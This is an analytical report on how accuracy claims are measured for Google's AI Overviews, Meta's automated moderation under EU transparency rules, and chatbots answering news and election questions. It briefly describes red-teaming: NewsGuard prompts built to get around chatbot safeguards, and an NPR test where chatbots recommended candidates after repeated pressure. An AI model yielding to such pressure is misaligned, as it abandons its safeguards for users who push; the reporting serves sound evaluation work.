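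Google had made a different promise a month before this test. It said that for many searches on topics such as health, it would use the summaries to tell people when it was important to seek expert advice. Not every question about babies calls for a doctor, and the researchers acknowledge that no agreed standard exists for when a warning is necessary. But warnings appeared on only 11% of the summaries, fewer than most readers of Google's statement would expect.

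### Health answers

The Guardian asked health charities and other experts to assess individual summaries for its January 2026 article *Google AI Overviews put people at risk of harm with misleading health advice*. One summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists said these patients need the opposite, because they must take in enough calories to tolerate treatment. Another gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for the patient's age, sex or ethnicity, which could lead someone with serious liver disease to think they were healthy. A third listed the Pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer.

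Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, and that those it could assess linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice. It later removed the summaries for two searches about the normal range of liver tests, but The Guardian found that slightly different wordings still produced summaries. The investigation showed that dangerous errors occur, but not how often, because its examples were specifically chosen.

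Two later studies tried to measure health answers more systematically and got very different results. Xu and colleagues found that cited pages supported 94.8% of health claims, the highest rate of any topic, but that figure comes from only 74 health summaries. Agnoli and colleagues, at Northwestern University, searched for 3,611 questions in September 2026. After correcting for HallOumi's strictness, they estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that had a citation.

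The main difference between the two studies was probably their questions. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, while the Northwestern team used HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic health conversations. Its questions had a median length of 31 words. Few people type that much into a search box, but Google has encouraged longer and more complex questions. One answer to a parent included an instruction to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which appeared on none of the cited pages.

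HealthBench also comes with marking criteria that physicians wrote for each question. GPT-4.1 graded the summaries against these criteria and gave them 38.2% of the available points overall, with 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. The completeness score is low partly because a summary of about 280 words can't cover everything a doctor might want to mention. More worryingly, where the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful statement to avoid, the summaries made such a statement in 22.2% of cases.

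Well-supported summaries were no more accurate than poorly supported ones in this study, so users can't judge a summary's accuracy by how well its links support it. Google showed no sources for 17.6% of summaries on high-risk questions, such as possible emergencies, compared with 6.4% on low-risk ones. Google had said in 2025 that it set "an even higher bar" for supporting information on health and similar topics.

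### Changes since the tests

All of the tests above took place before 12 November 2026, when Google began using Gemini 4 Hydrogen for the hardest AI Overview questions, according to *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026). Given the trend from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, the newer model's answers are probably more accurate, but that trend is no reason to assume that their links support them better.

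The summaries change even without an upgrade. When Xu and colleagues got a summary for the same search on two different days, the wording was identical in only 0.06% of cases and the set of links was identical in 0.24%. A researcher can estimate an average error rate from thousands of searches, but can't establish that a particular question will now be answered correctly. To compare Gemini 4 Hydrogen with its predecessor, testers would need to use the same questions and grading method again, as Oumi did in February, and publish the number of summaries they graded.

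## Automated moderation at Facebook and under EU reporting rules

Nobody outside a social media company can count the rule-breaking posts that its software missed, so the public has to rely on the company's own statistics. Documents leaked in 2021 showed how Facebook's employees privately judged the performance of its moderation software. The European Union now requires platforms to publish error rates for their moderation software.

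### Facebook's 97% and its employees' 3–5%

In October 2021 Facebook said that its software had found over 97% of the hate speech the company removed. The figure appeared in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021), a post by Guy Rosen, the company's vice president of integrity. It is a *proactive rate*, the share of removed content that a platform's software found before any user reported it. Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech was 23.6% when the company first published it.

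Rosen was responding to news stories about documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former product manager. In one of them, employees estimated that Facebook "may action as little as 3-5% of hate" and 0.6% of violence and incitement, according to Shacknews' *Facebook only moderates 3-5% of hateful content*. ("Action" is the company's word for enforcing its rules against a post, usually by removing it.)

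News outlets worded the estimate differently. CNN (2021) reported that Facebook removed as little as 3% to 5% of hate speech, because there was too much for human reviewers and software struggled with posts whose meaning depends on context. The Wall Street Journal, which first reported some of the documents, described the figure as a share of the *views* of hate speech. The two versions differ if the removed posts drew more or fewer views than the posts that stayed up. In both versions, "may" and "as little as" indicate a rough, low-end estimate.

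The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) contrasted the estimate with Mark Zuckerberg's 2020 testimony to Congress, which it summarised as a claim that Facebook removes 94% of the hate speech it finds. The 94% was probably Facebook's proactive rate at the time, which is a share of the hate speech it removes, not of what it finds. If so, the summary changed the figure's meaning, and members of Congress could have misunderstood it in the same way.

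The 97% and the 3% can both be true. Suppose that users publish 10,000 posts that break the rules and the platform removes 300 of them, of which its software found 291 and users reported 9. *Recall* is the share of all the rule-breaking content that the platform found or removed:

$$\text{proactive rate} = \frac{291}{300} = 97\% \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{300}{10{,}000} = 3\%$$

The proactive rate can fall when moderation improves. If the platform removed another 1,000 of these posts because users had reported them, recall would rise to 13%, but the proactive rate would fall to 22%. If the platform ignored all user reports, the proactive rate would reach 100%.

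The leaked estimate did not show that Facebook's 97% proactive rate was false. Rosen acknowledged that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". The rate shows that Facebook had moved from waiting for complaints to looking for hate speech itself, but it doesn't measure how much hate speech remains, which is what most people want to know.

### What prevalence shows and hides

Rosen argued that the right measure was *prevalence*, the share of content views that were of rule-breaking content. For hate speech it was about 0.05% and had fallen by almost half in the previous three quarters. He said Facebook removed a post automatically only when it was very confident that the post broke the rules, since it might otherwise delete posts by people describing or condemning abuse. When it was less sure, it could show the post to fewer people, which reduces prevalence but not the number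 of posts left up.

This is a good reply to the charge that Facebook did almost nothing about the other 95%, because a hateful post that 3 million people see does more harm than one that three people see, and recall counted by posts gives both the same weight. The reply is also compatible with the leaked estimate. If both figures are right and the estimate refers to views, about 500 of every million views were of hate speech, and Facebook removed the posts behind 15 to 25 of those 500 views.

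Even a tiny percentage of content views can be a very large number. In 2020 the Anti-Defamation League, a civil rights group, estimated from Facebook's data that users might see hate speech as often as 10 billion times a week, according to Fortune (2020). Facebook replied that the figures should not be used to make assumptions about the average user's experience. That is fair, but prevalence is also an average, and it doesn't show how unevenly people encounter abuse. At a prevalence of 0.05%, if all the hate speech reached only 1% of users, and they viewed as much content as everyone else, it would make up 5% of what they saw.

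Prevalence also depends on what Facebook forbids and on the people who label its samples. If the company changes its rules to allow a post, views of that post no longer count. Measured prevalence can also rise without any change in what users see. On Instagram, measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributed the apparent increase to better training for reviewers and changes in how they worked.

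Facebook commissioned the accounting firm EY to audit its metrics for the last quarter of 2021, as Rosen (2021) announced in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021*. Such an audit can test whether a company calculated prevalence correctly, but not whether prevalence was the right thing to measure.

### Meta's claims since 2025

In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, chief global affairs officer of Facebook's parent company, Meta, wrote that automated scanning for every kind of violation had led to "too many mistakes" (quoted in eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*). Meta said it would focus on serious violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. By August it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

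A company can achieve that reduction just by removing fewer posts, as Social Media Today pointed out about Meta's later figures. Suppose a platform removes 100 million posts, 10% of them wrongly. If it cuts removals to 25 million and still gets 10% wrong, its mistakes fall from 10 million to 2.5 million, a 75% reduction with no gain in accuracy. Meta did cut back in the EU, where research by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar, cited in the Danish report *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, found 74% less moderation on Instagram over the course of 2025.

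In December 2025 Meta published a more useful measure, *precision*, which is the share of removals that were correct. For the third quarter it was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) also described these mistakes as less than 0.1% of everything people had posted. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reported about 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in those three months, which is more than half a million a day combined.

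Meta's labellers estimate precision by reviewing samples of the content the company has acted against. Meta's *Precision* (2025) says the measure covers "the majority" of enforcement actions, so it excludes an unknown minority. The overall figure can also hide poor results for particular kinds of content. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) says Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam posts a quarter, compared with fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. If precision were 92% on 300 million spam removals and 60% on 8 million removals for violence, the overall figure would be 91%.

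By the middle of 2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The share of Instagram removals that were wrong fell from nearly 13% to about 8%, a substantial improvement if Meta measured both figures in the same way. Averages can also conceal short failures, such as a bug in late 2025 that more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for what Meta called "a very brief period".

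In 2026, Meta was replacing human reviewers with large language models. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) said in March that in early tests on adult sexual solicitation, the new systems caught over twice as much violating content as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta promised to switch to "AI-first enforcement" only where the technology had consistently beaten its existing systems in all its tests. By June the models handled about half of review requests, and Meta aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year, according to Wallace's *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (2026).

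Meta's average results are much more modest than its showcase. It told the Financial Times that its models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta gave The Guardian the same two figures in November, from its "latest tests". If human reviewers got 100 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, the models would get 87 wrong. Meta gave no sample size, list of languages or underlying error rate with these figures, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison.

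Meta is also starting to use AI to help measure prevalence, which could make its measurements more consistent but creates a new risk. Three Meta employees, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, warn in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) that when a moderation system and the people or programs checking it misread a rule in the same way, the resulting errors don't appear in the statistics.

### Evidence from outside Meta

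The outside evidence on these newer systems is mainly individual cases and employees' accounts. In October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting, then said the next day that its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles. The suspension was a serious mistake, but it is weak evidence on whether language models judge posts better than people do, because a security system seems to have caused it.

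That same month, the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused Meta of restricting his reach before an election. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. Prosecutors replied that the errors had varied by candidate, which they thought weakened Meta's explanation. The measures Meta listed for the electoral court included human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts, evidently because Meta did not want to rely on software alone where a mistake would do the most harm.

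Two of Meta's claims also look doubtful. In March, it said people would make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. In July, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that users whose accounts Meta had deleted by mistake could often appeal only to more AI. Meta also said its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online. Employees told The Guardian that the systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English. Both statements can be true, since a system can process a language without moderating it well.

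None of these cases gives an error rate. With tens of millions of wrongful removals a quarter, reporters could find many bad ones even if the new models were better than people. Meta's averages also don't show how the models perform under pressure. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, concluded in October 2026 that relying mainly on automated and crowdsourced moderation during a fast-moving election "remains an untested proposition", as Wallace reported.

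### What the Digital Services Act requires

Advertising law applies when a company chooses to make a claim, but Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Article 42 requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. These platforms must report twice a year, and smaller ones at least once a year.

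At first the platforms chose their own formats, which made their reports hard to compare. The EU then introduced common templates, and the first reports to use them were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). In the templates, platforms report the accuracy, precision and recall of automated removals and explain how they calculated them.

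The law does not define accuracy, which in moderation normally means the share of all decisions that were right, including decisions to leave acceptable posts alone. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposed that platforms report precision and recall, estimated from random samples. The proposal was sound because accuracy is nearly useless when few posts break the rules. If 1% do, software that removes nothing is 99% accurate.

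### What the platforms reported

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first reports that used the templates, covering the second half of 2025. Their work had partial funding from the European Research Council. Most platforms reported excellent results:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of rule-breaking items |
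|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 2% or less |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |

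The platforms did not report the last column, but it follows from the other three if they used the standard definitions on a single set of items. With accuracy *A*, precision *p* and recall *r*, the share of items that broke the rules is

$$s = \frac{1-A}{(1-r) + r(1-p)/p}$$

The numerator is the share of all decisions that were wrong. The denominator is the number of wrong decisions per rule-breaking item, counting both missed items and wrongful removals.

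The accuracy figures mean little. YouTube's software was 98.9% accurate on users' content, the same as software that did nothing would have been, and it caught only about one rule-breaking item in 670. This recall is so low that YouTube may have calculated it in an unusual way, and Trujillo and colleagues say the contrast with YouTube's recall for ads makes both figures hard to interpret. Facebook's 100% accuracy figure must be rounded, since its software missed 48% of rule-breaking content.

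The high recall figures are more suspicious than the low ones. Ordinary TikTok posts don't break the rules 96% of the time, so TikTok can't have calculated its recall from a random sample of them. It more likely used content that somebody had already caught. According to Social Media Today, TikTok also said that its automated systems had acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, which is exactly its recall figure. Shopifreaks (2026) gives the corresponding number for the first half of 2026 as 94.1% of *removals*. If TikTok's recall is the share of removals made by software alone, it has the same flaw as Facebook's proactive rate, because it leaves out violations that nobody found.

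TikTok's recall is far higher than Facebook's, but Facebook may look worse because it came closer to measuring what it had missed. The share of violating posts implied by Facebook's figures is much closer to what one would expect among ordinary posts. Snapchat's figures cannot all describe the same items, because 94% precision and 95% recall would put accuracy at about 89% or higher. Averaging separate results from different countries might explain this.

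The new figures are also hard to compare with older ones. Facebook's 52% recall covers automated moderation of all kinds of content in the EU, so it doesn't show that Facebook now catches ten times as much hate speech as in 2021. TikTok (2025) announced an "accuracy rate of 99.2%" for the first half of 2025. Six months later it reported 91.8% accuracy in the template and publicly highlighted its 97.6% precision. The drop in accuracy more likely reflects a change of definition than a tenfold increase in errors.

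### What counts as an error

Agarwal and colleagues note that the law would let a platform calculate accuracy in either of two ways, or merely describe it in words. The platform can have people re-check a random sample of decisions, which costs money but can uncover mistakes that nobody complained about. Or it can count every removal as correct unless a user successfully appeals it. Suppose a platform removes 1 million posts, 100,000 of them wrongly. If users appeal 20,000 of the wrongful removals and the platform reverses 10,000, the second method gives an accuracy of 99%, while the true figure is 90%.

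By that method, a platform can raise its measured accuracy by making appeals harder or rejecting more of them. This is a practical concern because in October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to let Facebook and Instagram users challenge moderation decisions effectively, according to EU Reporter (2025).

The appeals that do get through suggest that mistakes are common. Over two years, users contested about 165 million decisions with the platforms, which reversed roughly 30% of them, according to Commission figures cited by Agarwal and colleagues. Users can also go to independent dispute bodies, which reviewed more than 1,800 disputes in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, considers complaints about content that platforms left up as well as content they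 removed (*Transparency Report*, 2026). Neither the 30% nor the 52% is an error rate for moderation as a whole, since people mostly appeal when they think they have a good case.

Agarwal and colleagues show that appeals can still be used to test a platform's claims. Regardless of who appeals, the number of wrongful removals must be at least the number of justified reversals. If a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, and then reverses 47,000 out of 1 million, it has admitted that 4.7% were wrong. It has broken its promise unless more than 36% of those reversals were mistakes. A low number of reversals doesn't show that the platform kept its promise, because it may mean that few people appealed. The test also requires the platform to match each reversal to one of the removals it counted.

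A similar test works for recall. If a platform correctly removed at most 1 million posts and later confirmed that it had wrongly left up another 140,000 that users reported, its recall was at most 88%. Any other violating posts it missed would lower that limit.

I find this proposal convincing, partly because it comes from Meta employees and would expose Meta to more scrutiny. But the paper is purely theoretical and contains no data from Meta or any other platform. The main obstacle to using these tests in Europe, as the paper acknowledges, is that the Digital Services Act requires platforms to report how accurate they were but not to set a target in advance. Without a target, there is nothing to test the reported accuracy against. If the EU did require targets, platforms would have an incentive to choose easy ones, so the paper suggests requiring them to publish the targets they use internally.

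### Checks by researchers and auditors

The Act also requires platforms to send the EU's public Transparency Database a statement of reasons for each moderation decision that affects a user. Trujillo and colleagues compared 630 million of these statements with the platforms' own reports for the same six months. For actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms of service, Facebook's totals were fairly close, at 184 million in the database and 172 million in its report. YouTube reported 30 million such actions on users' content, but the database held only 170,000.

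The records were also inconsistent about automation. Facebook and Instagram reported using it extensively, yet they marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as involving no automation, which the researchers considered implausible because X had made practically all of them on the day the content appeared. The law also requires platforms to break down their results by language, but Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube did so by country, and Pinterest did not break them down at all.

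These comparisons can reveal errors in a platform's records, but they can't show whether its moderation decisions were correct. When two totals disagree, researchers can't tell which is right, and if a platform leaves the same decisions out of both, they won't notice. Checking precision would require access to removed posts, and checking recall would require a random sample of the posts that stayed up. Even public posts can be hard to get. In the same preliminary findings of October 2025, the Commission concluded that Meta and TikTok had not given researchers adequate access to public data.

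Auditors can see more, and Article 37 requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The results seem to be improving. According to KPMG (2026), itself an audit firm, the share of positive opinions rose from 72% in the first year to 79% in the second, and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. But these opinions concern whether a platform met its legal duties, and the Act sets no minimum for precision or recall. A platform that misses half of the rule-breaking content can still meet its reporting duty if it reports this accurately.

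## Claims that new chatbots make fewer factual errors

Anyone with an account can test a chatbot's answers, so claims about their accuracy are much easier to check than a platform's moderation statistics. News organisations, charities and testing companies have run many such tests. Developers usually report that a new model makes fewer factual errors than the one it replaces, but outside tests usually still find plenty of errors. These findings conflict less than headlines suggest, because most of the outside tests didn't ask old and new models the same questions.

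### What OpenAI and Google claimed

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. According to the company's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the model's responses with web search enabled were "~45% less likely to contain a factual error" than GPT-4o's. OpenAI also reported that when GPT-5 reasoned before answering, its responses were about 80% less likely to contain an error than o3's. The prompts, like those in the system card, were meant to represent ordinary ChatGPT traffic.

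These figures are higher than the reductions of 26% and 65% that the GPT-5 system card gave for the same pairs of models. The system card's percentages are for false claims, while the announcement's are for responses with at least one error. According to Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025), the system card also reported 44% fewer responses with "at least one major factual error", which is almost certainly the same result as the announcement's 45%. If so, OpenAI dropped the word "major" from its announcement, and responses with only minor mistakes counted as error-free.

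OpenAI also reported "about six times fewer" hallucinations than o3 on LongFact and FActScore, two public sets of open-ended factual questions. Outsiders can rerun that test, but they would have to use OpenAI's grading method as well as the same questions.

Some news coverage greatly overstated OpenAI's claim. Desmarais wrote in the Euronews article *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information* that OpenAI's latest model "claims to be 'hallucination-proof'". That phrase does not appear in OpenAI's announcement, and Euronews gave no source for it. OpenAI probably never called the model hallucination-proof, since it published error rates well above zero and wrote that GPT-5 was "significantly less likely to hallucinate" and that "more work remains to be done". To refute the 45% reduction that OpenAI did claim, a tester would have to count the errors of both GPT-4o and GPT-5.

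Google's statement about Gemini 2.5, which Desmarais also quoted, was vaguer. It promised "enhanced performance and improved accuracy" but gave no figure.

### False stories that chatbots repeated

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false stories. In August 2025 it chose ten false claims and wrote three prompts about each. One prompt was neutral, one assumed the claim was true, and one tried to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Desmarais reported that ten leading chatbots gave false information in 35% of their answers on average. The rate was 10% for Claude, 17% for Gemini, 40% for both ChatGPT and Meta's chatbot, and 57% for Inflection's Pi.

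Each chatbot gave only 30 answers, three for each of ten claims, so ChatGPT's 40% means 12 false answers. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 25% to 58%. The real uncertainty is larger, because a chatbot that repeats a false claim once will often repeat it when the prompt is worded differently. The results are enough to distinguish Claude's error rate from Pi's, but not ChatGPT's from Copilot's.

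NewsGuard asked chatbots only about stories it knew to be false, and two of its three prompts were designed to mislead the chatbot. The chatbots failed 35% of the time under these conditions, which would be rare in OpenAI's sample of ordinary traffic. Euronews misread the result in its headline, which said that one in three AI answers are false.

Ordinary users sometimes ask questions with a mistake in them, though. The British consumer group Which? included one in its test of AI tools. According to TechRound, the question mentioned a £25,000 annual allowance for ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts, when the real limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot both gave advice without correcting the figure, and a saver who followed the advice could have broken the tax rules.

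In a similar earlier test, OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts and found that o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The improvement is large, but a missing image is easier to detect than a wrong allowance, which a model can notice only if it knows or looks up the right one.

NewsGuard found that chatbots as a group repeated more falsehoods in August 2025 than a year earlier. Perplexity repeated none of the false claims in 2024 but gave false information in almost half of its answers in August 2025. The Decoder reported that Mistral's rate was unchanged at 36.67%, or 11 out of 30 answers. Part of the overall increase came from a change in when chatbots decline to answer, which makes it less direct evidence against the developers' claims. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*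 (2025), chatbots answered every prompt in August 2025 but had sometimes refused in 2024.

Suppose a chatbot refuses 30 of 100 such prompts, debunks the story in 50 and repeats it in 20. If it starts answering all 100 with the same accuracy, it will debunk the story in about 71 and repeat it in about 29. Readers will see about 43% more falsehoods and 43% more corrections, so the increase in falsehoods doesn't show that the model has become less accurate.

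Web search is the other likely cause. It lets a chatbot answer questions about events after its training, but it also exposes the chatbot to false reports about them. When a false story is new, the only pages about it may be the ones spreading it. Six of the ten chatbots repeated as fact a fabricated report that the speaker of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The story came from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting these sites directly in March 2025 but then cited the network's posts on the Russian platform VK instead.

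Search still helps on balance for some tasks. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* found that search improved models' fact-checking more than step-by-step reasoning did, though the gains were inconsistent. OpenAI measured its 45% and 80% reductions with search enabled, so those figures include both the benefits and the harms of search, averaged over many prompts for which good pages were available.

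By January 2026 the rate had fallen to a little over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). That round covered 11 chatbots, including DeepSeek, and ten claims then in the news. The fall is encouraging but is weak evidence of improvement. If NewsGuard again used three prompts per claim, chance alone could produce a difference of about seven points. One set of false stories may also be easier to debunk than another. NewsGuard ran the audit again in May but did not put an overall rate on its public page.

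In August 2026 NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR tested chatbots on false narratives spread by foreign governments. The chatbots mostly challenged the narratives, and so did the AI summaries in search results, though less reliably, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Chatbots had also resisted about two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts in August 2025, so the 2026 result does not by itself show improvement.

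NewsGuard doesn't publish all its prompts, but it gives prompts and false claims to researchers who ask, so they can check the weaknesses for themselves.

### How broadcasters and others graded news answers

The most widely reported figure about chatbots and news is also 45%, by coincidence. It comes from a study that the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published in October 2025. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries each put a set of 30 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The assistants misrepresented the news 45% of the time, according to Above the Law's *Stat(s) Of The Week* (2025).

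The 45% is the share of answers with at least one significant problem of any kind, most often poor sourcing, so "misrepresented" is too strong for many of them. According to Status-Q's *Fake (AI) News*, 31% of answers had missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, and 20% had major problems with accuracy, including outdated information. So at least 25% of all answers had a significant problem but no major inaccuracy. The 20% figure is the relevant one for the claim that a new model makes fewer factual errors.

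Gemini also raised the average a great deal, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing. If the four assistants gave equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

The EBU's deputy director general called the failings "systemic, cross-border, and multilingual", as DW reported. The study supports this, because the problems appeared in many countries and languages. It is much weaker evidence on whether assistants are improving. In an earlier test by the BBC alone, about half of the answers had significant problems, according to Tech.co's *Half of AI Answers About News Contain ‘Significant Issues’*. The later study's 45% is only slightly lower, and that study involved many more broadcasters. Public broadcasters also have a stake in the result, since assistants that summarise the news compete with them for readers, though that does not make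 their grading wrong.

In March 2025, before GPT-5 existed, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search products on citations only. It gave each product 200 news articles from 20 publishers and asked it to identify each article and credit the source. The products were wrong in more than 60% of 1,600 queries, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%. ChatGPT Search, the only product to answer every query, was completely right on 28% and completely wrong on 57%.

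The Next Web wrote in 2026 that these numbers "have not improved", citing a newer study by Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models. That study tested a different task, so it doesn't show whether chatbots have become better at identifying news articles.

Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Its best-known result, quoted in Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), is that answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time". About 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so more than half failed without one. Bias and poor sources are faults too, but OpenAI had claimed only fewer factual errors, so the 36% figure is more relevant to its claim. That rate is still far too high for questions about elections, and The Star's *Chatbots struggle with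 news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) adds that the chatbots often sounded confident when they were wrong.

### Voting rules and other facts that change

In a test that began in 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Its staff graded the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* gives the number of models as five. They were probably Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the five named in TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, which covered a matching report the same week.

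Many of the answers in Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. The most common weaknesses involved facts that vary by time or place. Chatbots presented old figures and policies as current, and several gave one UK nation's rules as if they applied across the UK. Disrupts' headline that chatbots "fail" is harsher than these findings.

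Five models answering 22 questions a day for ten weeks would produce about 7,700 answers. That is enough to show that a chatbot can get a fact wrong one day and right the next, which a single round of testing would miss. But results from 22 questions can't be generalised to everything people ask about public life. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes the benchmark as publicly available and auditable, though developers may eventually train their models on its questions. The planned later reports could show real improvement if Full Fact keeps enough of the questions the same.

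The clearest improvement in any of the outside tests was in answers about American elections. The election nonprofit States United collected 497 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search results in September and October 2025, and another 402 in January and February 2026. The share with verifiable factual errors fell from 8.2% to zero for ChatGPT and from 6.9% to zero for Google, according to States United's *AI and Elections* (2026).

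Google's zero errors are less impressive than ChatGPT's because, partway through the second round, Google began replacing its written summaries of election questions with lists of links. The researchers used two Google set-ups, and all 79 answers from one and many from the other were lists of this kind. Each contains nine words of standard text and no facts about voting, so it can't be wrong. The change may well have been sensible, but it reduced errors by withholding answers rather than improving them.

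ChatGPT did answer, but States United found that its accurate answers were often incomplete. It left declared candidates out of 88.9% of its lists for governors' races and mentioned the state's official election site in only 39.4% of its answers. The second round covered three states, down from six. ChatGPT made no errors in this sample, but if it gave 150 answers, for example, its true error rate could still be as high as 2%.

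A larger group of chatbots did worse that autumn. The consulting firm Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions to seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG). NPR reported the results the day before the midterm elections, in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

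Error rates varied widely around the average. Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. The other four chatbots (three Google products and Perplexity) averaged about 7%, assuming every chatbot answered the same number of questions. Claude had been the most accurate of the ten chatbots in NewsGuard's audit a year earlier, so rejecting false stories is evidently a different skill from knowing registration deadlines. In one case, Claude gave deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, a more dangerous error than giving earlier ones.

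Anthropic objected that IFPG had run part of the research through an API, the interface that lets other software use a model, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The concern is reasonable because most voters use the website or app. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and on the web and found them similar. That comparison was internal, and publishing it would help to settle the question. Anthropic also said that it had recently changed Claude's default instructions on its website to improve how it handles requests for voting advice. The change may help future users, but it doesn't show that the October figure was wrong.

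According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI objected that the experiment "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response" and was not representative of how most voters use ChatGPT. The objection seems to refer to a separate test in which NPR tried to get five chatbots to recommend candidates in New York. All five declined at first, but four listed candidates after two or three prompts, including one saying the user was in a hurry. The objection is fair for that test, but it does not apply to the questions about deadlines and polling places, which voters really ask and which have right answers.

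### Which tests can show improvement

| Test | What counted as a fault | Result | Comparison with another round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tow Center, March 2025 | Wrong article or source | Over 60% | None |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | Repeating a false story | 35% | Higher than in 2024; just over 28% in January 2026 |
| EBU and BBC, October 2025 | Any significant problem | 45% | About half in an earlier BBC test |
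| States United, early 2026 | A verifiable factual error | 0% | 7–8% a few months earlier, in more states |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Error, bias or poor sources | 90% on elections | None |
| Full Fact, October 2026 | Five criteria | Mixed | First of a series |
| IFPG, October 2026 | Wrong or outdated voting information | 13.9% | None |

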